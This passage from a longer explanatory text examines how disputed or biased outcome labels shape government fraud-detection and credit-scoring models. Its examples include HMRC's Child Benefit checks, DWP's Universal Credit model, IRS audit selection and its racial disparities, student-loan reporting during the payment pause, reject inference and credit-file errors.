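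However, the estimated savings depend on the same disputed labels. HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, based on about 9,500 ineligible claims. That is roughly £6,300 per claim, or 2.7 years of benefit for a family with two children. If some of those families were still entitled to the benefit, part of the saving is money that HMRC should have paid them.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different procedure. Staff now check employment records first, and claimants have a month to reply before their payments stop. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic, and families whose child was born after the absence. It also no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, has shortened the initial form, and accepts evidence online. At first it opened only 50 enquiries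 a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

By late July staff had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and concludes that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims. He acknowledges that the earlier figure includes people whom the employment check would now remove. Without them, the first rollout's figure is about 51%, so the new targeting has not yet raised the proportion of investigated claimants found ineligible. The rate may still rise, because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and, in the first rollout, the findings of ineligibility came last. The clearest improvement so far is that fewer eligible families lose their payments while they wait.

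HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to search further back for absences again, this time with safeguards against flagging people whose time abroad ended before their claim began.

### Machine learning for Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other British benefits, does use a trained model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. These are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department introduced the model in 2021 and was still using it in April 2026. Officials investigate the requests that the model rates as risky. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried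 out* reports that the department used to hold up claims during these checks, but stopped after complaints from claimants and politicians.

In December 2024 the Guardian published the findings of an internal fairness assessment that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information law. The department had found statistically significant differences in the model's results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It defended the model by saying that an official always makes the final decision. In early 2025, according to The Stack, officials promised MPs that analysts from outside the model's team would oversee further fairness tests and that the annual accounts would include the results. They also confirmed that the department was developing models to find undeclared partners, self-employment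 and savings.

As in Amsterdam, a fairness test that relies on officials' decisions inherits any bias in them. A foreign claimant whose documents are abroad may fail a check that a British claimant would pass, and the model's prediction about him would then seem correct.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. Greenwood (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*, replied for the department that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", but gave no figures. Her answer is consistent with the earlier accounts if an official reviews each flagged claim and decides whether to refer it. But a model that selects which claims the official sees could still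 create a feedback loop.

Little is publicly known about the training labels. The government's auditors reported in 2023 that developers had trained the model for advances on past claims and fraud referrals. It matters whether the model learned to predict referrals, which record someone's suspicion, or confirmed cases, which record the result of an investigation. It also matters whether claimants who stopped replying were labelled as fraudsters, labelled as having withdrawn, or left out. The department has a much larger store of outcomes in its Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims. Staff had completed 1.15 million reviews by the time of a parliamentary report in February 2026, which Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises. The department describes these as checks on claims at risk of being wrong, so they are not a random sample.

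The department does not have a formal programme of random checks on advances either. It estimates that fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Those ranges overlap so much that fraud may have fallen sharply or not at all. Random checks would narrow the ranges and reveal fraud that the model misses.

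## Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one in 200 individual tax returns. It picks nearly all of them because something looks wrong, so its findings depend on which returns it chose, just as police records depend on where police looked. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns. Researchers can use those audits to estimate what it would have found in the returns it didn't audit, which nobody could do with the police records in Oakland.

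### How the agency picks returns

Since the 1970s the IRS has used statistical models to score returns by how likely they are to understate the tax owed. The details are secret, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) describes the traditional method as a form of linear discriminant analysis, which computes a weighted sum of items from a return, with the weights chosen to best separate accurate returns from inaccurate ones. The IRS flags other returns using simple rules, and it starts a few audits because of tips.

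A separate system selects most of the audited returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports people in low-paid work. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a family owes, the government pays the family the difference. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts its cost at $64 billion a year for about 31 million households. In 2014 the maximum credit ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. To count towards the credit, a child must have lived with the claimant for over half the year and be related to the claimant in a way the rules allow, so a man who helps to raise his girlfriend's son cannot claim the boy unless he marries her.

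The selection system, called the Dependent Database, checks claims against birth and custody records and calculates risk scores. No employee reviews its choices. In 2014, people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) filed 19% of returns but faced about half of all audits, nearly always by mail. In about two-thirds of those audits, the IRS withheld the refund until the audit was finished. The high audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement to save the credit from cuts.

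The IRS conducts its random audits through the National Research Program. It sorts returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and refundable credits, then picks returns at random within each group. Analysts weight the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners check nearly every line of these returns, whereas a mail audit usually covers a few issues. They audited 71,878 returns this way for the years 2010 to 2014. The agency also uses the results to update its scoring models, so the models can learn from returns chosen at random rather than on suspicion.

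### Three returns and three targets

Even a perfectly accurate model needs a target, and the choice of target can change who faces an audit. Suppose the IRS can audit only one of these three EITC claimants:

| Claimant | Chance of an error | Credit over-claimed if wrong | Other tax underpaid if wrong | Expected over-claimed credit | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitress who may have left out some tips | 80% | $300 | $100 | $240 | $320 |
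| Father whose children may live elsewhere | 50% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Plumber who may be hiding cash jobs | 40% | $3,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 | $6,000 |

A model picks the waitress for audit if it predicts the chance of an error, the father if it predicts over-claimed credits, and the plumber if it predicts the total tax underpaid.

### The chance of an error or its size

Black and colleagues trained models on the random audits and tested them on a quarter of the returns that they had set aside. Each model could choose 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time. An audit counted as finding an error if the taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200. These are yearly figures for the whole country:

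| Model | Target | Tax found | Audits that found no error | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount underpaid | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was much better than the older method at finding returns with errors, but it found half as much underpaid tax. It selected mostly people with low to middle incomes and nobody from the top fifth of incomes, where underpayments are larger but harder to predict.

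When the researchers changed the target to the amount, the same kind of model found more than three times as much tax and moved most of the audits to people with high incomes. This came close to the audits someone would choose if they knew every true underpayment. But nearly a quarter of the audits were of people who had made no significant error. Adding fairness constraints to the old target worked badly. A model required to catch the same share of errors at every income level found only $0.7 billion.

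Money is the larger obstacle. An audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The researchers tried fixing the budget at $125 million, instead of fixing the number of audits, and choosing the returns with the best predicted yield per dollar. Nearly all the audits then fell on people with low incomes, whichever target the model used. The IRS's actual choices in 2014 looked similar. A better target may therefore make little difference if the agency can afford only cheap audits.

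### Estimating race from names and addresses

Tax returns do not ask about race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it for 148 million returns. They used the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, and assumed that these are independent of one another among people of the same race. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a taxpayer is Black are then

P(Black)/P(not Black) × r(first name) × r(surname) × r(neighbourhood).

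Each r is how common the item is among Black people divided by how common it is among everyone else. If 12% of people are Black, the starting odds are 0.136. For someone with ratios of 3, 2 and 4, multiplying the starting odds by all three gives odds of about 3.3, a probability of 77%.

The researchers turned these probabilities into two estimates of the gap in audit rates. The "probabilistic" estimate assigns 77% of that person's return to the Black group and 23% to the other group. This blurs the groups together and tends to understate the gap. The "linear" estimate fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1, and reads off the difference between the two ends. It tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things like poverty. With very large samples, the estimates approach

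probabilistic = D − E[Cov(A, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear = D + E[Cov(A, b | B)] / Var(b).

Here D is the true gap, A is 1 if the IRS audited the return, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability of being Black. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the estimates. To check whether they are, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter registrations, which record race. Both covariances were positive, since Black taxpayers were audited more often than others with the same b, and people with a higher b were audited more often than others of the same race.

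The two estimates of the gap for 2014 are 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The assumption of independence is probably false, but using the neighbourhood alone gave similar results. A separate study of tenants in subsidised housing also found a gap.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but that explains only about a fifth of the difference in audit rates. Most of the difference arises among EITC claimants, where Black taxpayers were still audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the gap was at most 0.2 percentage points. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, since a computer selects most EITC audits without using data on race.

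### How the target produces the gap

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, using the randomly audited claimants as the population. Every method audited about 1.45% of claimants, the same share as the IRS. Two methods ranked returns by a random forest's predictions, and two by what the random audits had found, which no agency could know in advance.

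| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's own choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated |
| Predicted over-claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True over-claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

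The model that predicted over-claimed credits nearly reproduced the IRS's results. When the model predicted the total underpayment, the gap reversed. This is strong evidence that what the model is trained to predict matters, especially as government documents say the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits.

The two targets capture different errors. In the random audits, examiners disallowed at least one dependant on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues think lower marriage rates may contribute, because the rules exclude an unmarried partner's child. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they seem to qualify for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black.

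Prediction errors add to the gap, which was almost 2 percentage points but would still have been 1.1 with perfect knowledge of over-claimed credits. One possible reason is that birth certificates more often lack the father's details when a Black taxpayer claims the child, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm a father's claim.

If the target were changed, the model would audit Black claimants about a quarter as often as other claimants. With perfect knowledge, it would audit them nearly half as often, so the new model would probably miss some Black claimants with large underpayments.

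The IRS has a practical reason to prefer checking credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The new target would raise the share of audits that examine these business returns from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit from roughly $33 to $345. The extra tax found, about $4,200 per audit, would easily cover the added cost, although some of it would be lost on appeal or be impossible to collect. The agency would also need more examiners who understand business accounts.

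### What random audits get wrong

These simulations treat the results of random audits as the truth. Random selection removes the bias from how the agency chooses returns to audit (e(x) in the formula at the start). But examiners can still miss real errors (m(x)) or record false ones (f(x)).

Random audits miss a lot of underreported tax. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the IRS estimates the amount missed. The IRS compares examiners who have audited similar returns and calculates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. For 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. For people who run their own unincorporated businesses, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. If the method is right, the random audits found about half of the tax that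 individuals failed to report, and just over two-fifths of the unreported tax on these businesses.

The adjusted figures are uncertain too. They are too low if every examiner misses the same kind of evasion, and too high if the "best" examiners report errors that do not exist. The IRS says it cannot test this by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers looked at returns with income above $30 million and generally identified different problems than the usual examiners did.

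Elzayn and colleagues expect the income that audits miss to have little effect on their results, because earlier research found the worst inaccuracies at the top of the income distribution. But someone who hides enough income can look poor. Of about 1.9 million taxpayers who reported losses or no income, audits moved 37% into a higher income category. Still, the missed income probably strengthens the case for targeting total underpayment, since the audits seem especially likely to miss business income.

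The study's explanation of the gap would be weaker if some audit findings were false. When a taxpayer does not answer a mail audit, the IRS generally disallows the claim, much as HMRC did with Child Benefit. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the person did not reply, the letter could not be delivered, or the evidence was insufficient. Some of those people will have been entitled to the credit. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

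The 75% refers to ordinary mail audits, and it is unclear how often random audits are decided by a failure to reply. But a fairly small difference in reply rates between the groups could matter. Suppose 16% of claimants in both groups really had claimed a dependant wrongly. If one in eight of the Black claimants who had claimed correctly lost a dependant for not replying, and nobody else did, the audits would show the same 27% and 16%. Family structure is also a plausible explanation, so failures to reply need not account for the whole difference. The agency could find out how much they account for by checking school or medical records for a sample of people who did not reply.

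The random audits also cannot show who was dishonest. According to GAO, the IRS does not have enough data to separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes.

### Changes since 2023

The first version of the racial disparity study appeared in January 2023. In May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the study, and that it was considering a broader target than over-claimed EITC. In September the IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce mail audits of refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other selection methods.

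Fewer mail audits would help but would not correct the scoring. If the agency halved EITC audits for all claimants, the audit rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants, so Black claimants would still be audited at nearly three times the rate of others. The change to the risk scores might reduce that ratio, but it is not clear by how much.

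The plan also relied on new money to audit the rich. Congress gave the IRS $79 billion in extra funding in 2022 but had cut this to $26 billion by March 2026, according to *Snapshot*, a review of the spending. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's watchdog for the IRS, reported that the agency's staff fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025. The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that its headcount has barely changed.

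Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audits of partnerships, which many wealthy people use, fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, as WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* reports. Treasury officials instead cite a 12% rise in enforcement revenue early in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the smaller agency will turn to cheap mail audits of refundable credits, which would fit the simulations with a fixed budget.

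Frank Bisignano, who now runs the IRS, says technology helps it target audits more efficiently. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that there were hundreds by September 2026, some without a risk assessment. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) suggests feeding audit results back into the models that choose cases. If those results came only from returns the models had chosen, this could create a feedback loop, and the random sample of returns would become more important.

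But that sample has shrunk from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 a year in the early 2010s and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS has also changed how it selects the returns. For 2021, it picked 1,500 at random from groups that an AI model had formed, so that every taxpayer had some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because the model predicted a large change in the tax owed. Audits of those 2,500 may uncover more unpaid tax, but on their own they do not represent taxpayers in general.

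The sample used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns a year and now has fewer than 500, perhaps 100 of them from Black claimants. With a simple random sample of that size, the ten-point difference in disallowed dependants would have a margin of error of about nine points, even if the IRS knew every claimant's race. Researchers could pool several years, as Elzayn and colleagues did, but would need about five times as many years to match the precision of the larger sample. In 2024 officials told GAO that they were exploring ways to supplement the sample with results from ordinary audits. The IRS selects returns for those audits because it suspects errors, so using the results would bring selection bias back into the data.

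## Credit files and the meaning of default

A credit file lists a person's debts and shows whether payments arrived on time. Three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. Lenders, card companies and loan servicers, which the law calls "furnishers", send them the information, usually every month. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has acknowledged that companies generally have no legal duty to report, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2020). A tenant can therefore pay her rent on time for ten years without the payments appearing in her file, but if she moves out owing a month's rent, a debt collector may well report the debt.

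Companies that produce credit scores train their models on credit files. They typically take files as they stood on some past date and label a file "default" if any account fell at least 90 days behind in the next 24 months. Under this rule, someone who forgets a $30 store-card bill for three months defaults even if she never misses a mortgage payment, while someone who makes every payment 80 days late does not. Other organisations use different thresholds. A federal student loan enters default only after 270 days of missed payments, so a borrower can be in default under the credit-score rule but not under the government's.

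For credit files, the ground truth is whether a borrower paid what she owed on time. Lenders usually record this well, because their income depends on it. But Congress can change what a borrower owes or what lenders report about her, and it did both in March 2020.

### The student-loan payment pause

Section 3513 of the CARES Act, the main American pandemic relief law, suspended payments on most federal student loans. It also required the Education Department to have each suspended payment reported "as if it were a regularly scheduled payment made by a borrower", in the text published by NCLC, a consumer law centre. Like a birth certificate issued after an adoption, the resulting record was a deliberate fiction with a good purpose. No payments were due, so marking these borrowers as late would have been wrong.

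For most debts other than student loans, a borrower who was already behind when a lender granted pandemic relief stayed "delinquent" in the file, according to the law firm BCLP's guide, *The CARES Act Modifications to FCRA Obligations on Furnishers of Credit Information*. Student-loan borrowers who were behind but not yet in default became "current". WAMC, a public radio station, reported that the servicer Great Lakes had at first coded the paused loans wrongly and that some of its customers' credit scores fell.

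Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year servicers did not report missed ones to the credit bureaus. Credit files were now inaccurate in a different way, because borrowers owed the money. The Education Department even reset loans to current in its own records once they were more than 90 days late. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York combined the department's data with credit files to estimate how many people had stopped paying. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that 9.7 million borrowers were behind by the autumn of 2024. Loans at least 30 days late made up 15.6% of all student debt, slightly more than before the pandemic.

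Meanwhile, scores had risen:

| Borrowers' status in 2019 | Median score before | Median score after | What changed in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, but not in default | 501 (end of 2019) | 575 (end of 2020) | The pause marked their loans as current |
| In default | 564 (early 2022) | 608 (early 2023) | A programme called Fresh Start marked defaulted loans as current |

The share of student-loan borrowers with subprime credit scores (below 620) fell from 36.3% in 2019 to 28.3% in 2024. The Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access* found that erasing old defaults improved scores "almost mechanically" and gave borrowers more access to other loans.

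The missed payments reached credit files in early 2025. The recorded delinquency rate rose from below 1% to nearly 8% in one quarter, according to Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*. In that quarter, 2.2 million borrowers' credit scores fell by more than 100 points, according to CBS News' *Student borrowers' credit scores are taking a hit. Here's why that matters*. In data from before the pandemic, a first serious delinquency on a student loan lowered scores of 760 or more by an average of 171 points, compared with 87 for scores below 620.

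About 3.6 million people defaulted on federal student loans between October 2025 and March 2026, and their average credit score fell from 567 to 476, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was at least 90 days late, although the rate at which loans became seriously late had fallen from 14.3% to 7.7% (Farrington, 2026, in *New York Fed*).

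### What a model would learn from the pause

Suppose 1,000 people with student loans have otherwise identical files. In an ordinary two-year period, 100 of them fall 90 days behind on the student loan, and 60 people fall that far behind on a card or car loan. Twenty people are in both groups, so 140 people, or 14%, default. During the pause, only the 60 card and car loan defaulters can appear in the files as defaulters, so a model trained on those years learns a risk of 6%. If 8% of similar people without student loans default, the model will rank student-loan borrowers as safer, although they are much riskier in ordinary times.

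The example assumes that the pause did not change how people handled other debts. It probably did, since borrowers had more cash each month. *Debt Moratoria*, a study of credit files from that period, found that many borrowers used the pause to take on more private debt.

The payment pause also affects a model's inputs. In a credit file, three years of suspended student loan payments look like three years of perfect ones, whether or not the borrower could have paid. Marking the paused months as missing would be more accurate, but it would not show whether the borrower would have paid. Restoring the late marks from 2019 would help with only about a quarter of the people who have since defaulted, because nearly 30% were paying on time in 2019 and almost half had no student loan yet or owed no payment.

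Training on 2025 alone could cause the opposite error. Some people who would have defaulted in 2021 or 2022 defaulted after the pause instead, so defaults that would have been spread over several years came close together. Another wave may follow, because about 7 million borrowers on the SAVE repayment plan, which courts blocked, have been in forbearance and could not fall behind.

Among borrowers who defaulted on their student loans, 56% of those with credit cards were behind on at least one card by early 2026, and nearly 40% of those with car loans were behind on a car loan. Some of them may have fallen behind because student-loan payments resumed, but the missing student-loan entries would still have been a useful warning to anyone who lent to them in 2024, including car lenders.

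### Applicants who were refused

Credit files contain no outcome for a loan that a lender refused to make, a problem known as selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from Lending Club, an American online lender. They cover 390,644 applications, of which 337,277 were refused and 53,367 became loans with a usable outcome. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of those loans, or 16%. The records alone are consistent with any default rate across all applicants from 2%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 89%, if none of them would have.

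Lenders use methods known as reject inference to estimate whether the applicants they refused would have defaulted. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had a rare chance to test these methods because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. 66% of these borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted.

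The last column shows the share of defaulters among the applicants each model would have approved, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%:

| What the lender does with refused applicants | What it has to assume | Defaulters among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | Refused and approved people with the same recorded details repay equally often | 23.9% |
| Labels them all as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 31.4% |
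| Labels them by their credit bureau score | The bureau's score is right about them | 25.1% |
| Scores them with a model of approved applicants and labels those above a cutoff as defaulters | The model still works for people unlike the ones it was trained on | 24.6% |
| Parcelling: labels a share of each score band as defaulters, usually a higher share than among approved applicants | The lender guesses the extra risk correctly | 24.0% |
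| Heckman model: estimates approval and default together | Hidden influences on the two follow a known statistical distribution | 23.8% |
| Reweighting: counts approved applicants who resemble refused ones more heavily | The same details mean the same risk, and some such people got loans | 23.5% |
| Labels only refused applicants who are fairly similar to approved ones and whose outcome seems clear | The model is right about those cases | 22.1% |

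The researchers designed the last method themselves, but it improved on ignoring refused applicants by less than two percentage points, and they describe the potential of reject inference as modest. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter was the worst choice, although the label would have been correct for about three-quarters or more of them. Leaving them out did fairly well, probably because Monedo automated its approvals and the model had the data behind them. In simulations where staff often overruled the score for reasons missing from the data, the Heckman model did better.

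Refused applicants matter more for testing a model than for training it. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested models only on approved borrowers, their estimates of ranking accuracy (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) were off by about 0.12. The error fell to about 0.01 when they added refused applicants, drew outcomes for them at random using probabilities from an earlier score, and averaged the results over many draws. This method works only if the earlier score is roughly right about the people it helped to exclude.

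Statisticians have another approach, which requires a detail that predicts default but played no part in the decision to lend. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in 9,780 applications to a German bank. An earlier analysis he co-wrote used the number of months at the current address, which had no visible effect on approval but did not predict default. The credit bureau score did predict default, so the bank had relied on it. None of the 13 details qualified, nor did any of six in a larger set of Lending Club data. Any lender that is good at choosing borrowers will use whatever predicts default, which leaves statisticians few details that meet both requirements.

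### Lending to a random few

Suppose 400 self-employed people with identical credit files apply for $1,000 loans. A loan officer looks at their bank statements, which are not in the model's data, and approves the 100 with the healthiest ones. Five of them default. Of the 300 she refuses, 105 would have defaulted, but the lender does not know that. If all 400 had received loans, 27.5% would have defaulted.

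| Method | Estimated defaulters among the 300 refused | Estimated default rate for all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, or reweight | 15 | 5% |
| Parcelling, assuming twice the risk | 30 | 9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 300 | 76% |
| Lend to 60 of them, drawn by lot | about 105 | about 27.5% |

In the last row, the lender should see about 21 defaults among the 60, each of whom represents five people. Chance could move the estimate for all 400 to between about 19% and 37%, but the other three answers are still outside that range. The lender also begins to learn which of the people it refuses would repay. If it loses $600 on each default and earns $100 on each good loan, the experiment costs about $8,700. It also harms the 21 borrowers who default, because they now have a default in their files.

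Lenders that make small loans can afford to approve applicants they would normally reject. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian lender that approved a random 4% of new applicants whatever their score, for first loans of up to about $36. The online lender in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) approved every application for three weeks. A mortgage bank could hardly do the same, and whether someone repays $36 may not help much in predicting how they would handle a mortgage.

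### Thin files

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson partly got around the problem for mortgages by checking how refused applicants paid their other debts. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), they used TransUnion credit files to measure how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted serious delinquency on those debts over the next two years. Its ranking accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants with incomes in the bottom quarter than for everyone else.

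One possible cause of the gap is the model. American law forbids lenders to use race in scoring, and a formula fitted mostly to white, better-off borrowers might work poorly for other people. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 applicants. They fitted separate models for each group, and then reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

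Differences in the files themselves explained much more of the gap. The score's ranking accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made a file less informative. When the researchers sorted applicants into nine groups by the length and variety of their credit history and by their past defaults, these differences accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. This rough calculation does not prove that longer files would remove that share. Most of the remainder came from people with no default on file. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce it, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

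An uninformative score can harm a group even if it is right on average. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 5%. Two groups each contain 50 people with a risk of 2% and 50 with a risk of 18%. In the first group, the files show which people are low-risk, so the bank lends to those 50. In the second, the files are too thin to tell people apart, so everyone is given a risk score of 10%, the group's true average, and nobody gets a loan. The 50 low-risk applicants in the second group then cannot build the credit history that would have distinguished them. Blattner and Nelson estimate, using a model of the mortgage market, that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

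Their results are limited because they inferred race from names and addresses and checked the score against defaults that also came from credit files. If lenders report missed payments less reliably for one group, part of the measured gap could come from that difference in reporting.

### Wrong files and disputes

The best measurement of errors in American credit files is still a study the Federal Trade Commission published in early 2013. Its researchers helped 1,001 people go through their reports from all three bureaus and dispute anything that looked wrong. Of these, 26% found at least one error that could have affected their score, and 21% got a report changed. The score changed for 13%, and for 5% it rose enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a lower interest rate.

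These figures could be too low, because people are unlikely to dispute mistakes in their favour and may not notice that a loan is missing. They could also be too high, since a change does not prove that the entry was wrong. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and it must delete anything it cannot verify. A lender's failure to answer therefore helps the borrower, whereas HMRC and the IRS count silence against the claimant.

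When the lender does answer, it often just compares the disputed entry with its own records. That will catch a payment mistyped on the way to the bureau, but not one the lender credited to the wrong customer. In a 2015 follow-up, the commission interviewed 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded, and nearly 70% still believed that something in their report was wrong. A borrower who loses a dispute can add a short statement to the file, but scoring models do not use it. A dispute also cannot help someone whose file is accurate but nearly empty.

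### Whether recorded repayment is enough

Lenders have a good reply to many of these complaints. A bank that makes a car loan needs to know whether the borrower will repay it, not whether the borrower is honest, careless or unlucky. A record of payments measures repayment much more directly than an arrest measures crime. A file with a few mistakes can still be useful if the resulting score ranks borrowers well.

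This holds for much everyday lending, where applicants resemble past borrowers and reporting rules stay the same. It failed during the pause, when a model could have predicted the records perfectly and still been wrong about who would pay once the bills resumed. It also fails for refused applicants, who have no recorded repayment to predict, and it does not cover landlords and employers, who use credit data to learn about something other than loans.

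Scores can also cause some of the defaults they predict. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) tests this using a scoring rule that counts several loan enquiries within 14 days as one. People whose enquiries fell just outside that window lost about five points on average, although nothing else in their files differed. The lower score did not increase defaults among people with clean records, but among those with earlier negative marks it raised them by 3.2 percentage points over two years, presumably because it made credit more expensive or harder to get. For this group, at least 13% of the link between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

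A lender that only wants to rank borrowers has no reason to fix this. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit such defaults if it aimed to forecast accurately, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from everyone else, because the extra defaults make its score look better. They also inflate ranking accuracy, the measure used in most of the studies above.

### SCHUFA, medical debt and newer scores

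The main legal dispute in Europe has been over who makes the decision. A German woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law generally prohibits automated decisions that significantly affect someone, unless the person has consented, a contract requires them or a law with suitable safeguards allows them. When such a decision is allowed, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

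In a second judgment that day, the court ruled that credit bureaus may not keep data on a discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register does. The German register deleted it after six months, while SCHUFA had kept it for three years. So it can be unlawful to keep an entry even if it is accurate. In February 2025 the court added, in an Austrian case, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. These rulings help people find wrong inputs, but they do not require a bureau to show that its definition of default is sensible.

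American regulators have argued about which debts belong in credit files. A medical bill can go to a collector while the patient and the insurer are still disputing who should pay it. In 2014 the CFPB found that people whose collections were mostly medical repaid their loans about as well as others with scores ten points higher, so these entries were a poor guide even to repayment, which is what lenders use them to predict. In 2022 and 2023 the three national credit bureaus stopped listing medical collections that had been paid, were less than a year old or were under $500. The CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to remove the rest, about $49 billion owed by 15 million people, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July with the agreement of the CFPB's new leadership. In October the agency said that federal law overrides state bans on reporting medical debt. That left the credit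 bureaus' voluntary limits as the main national protection.

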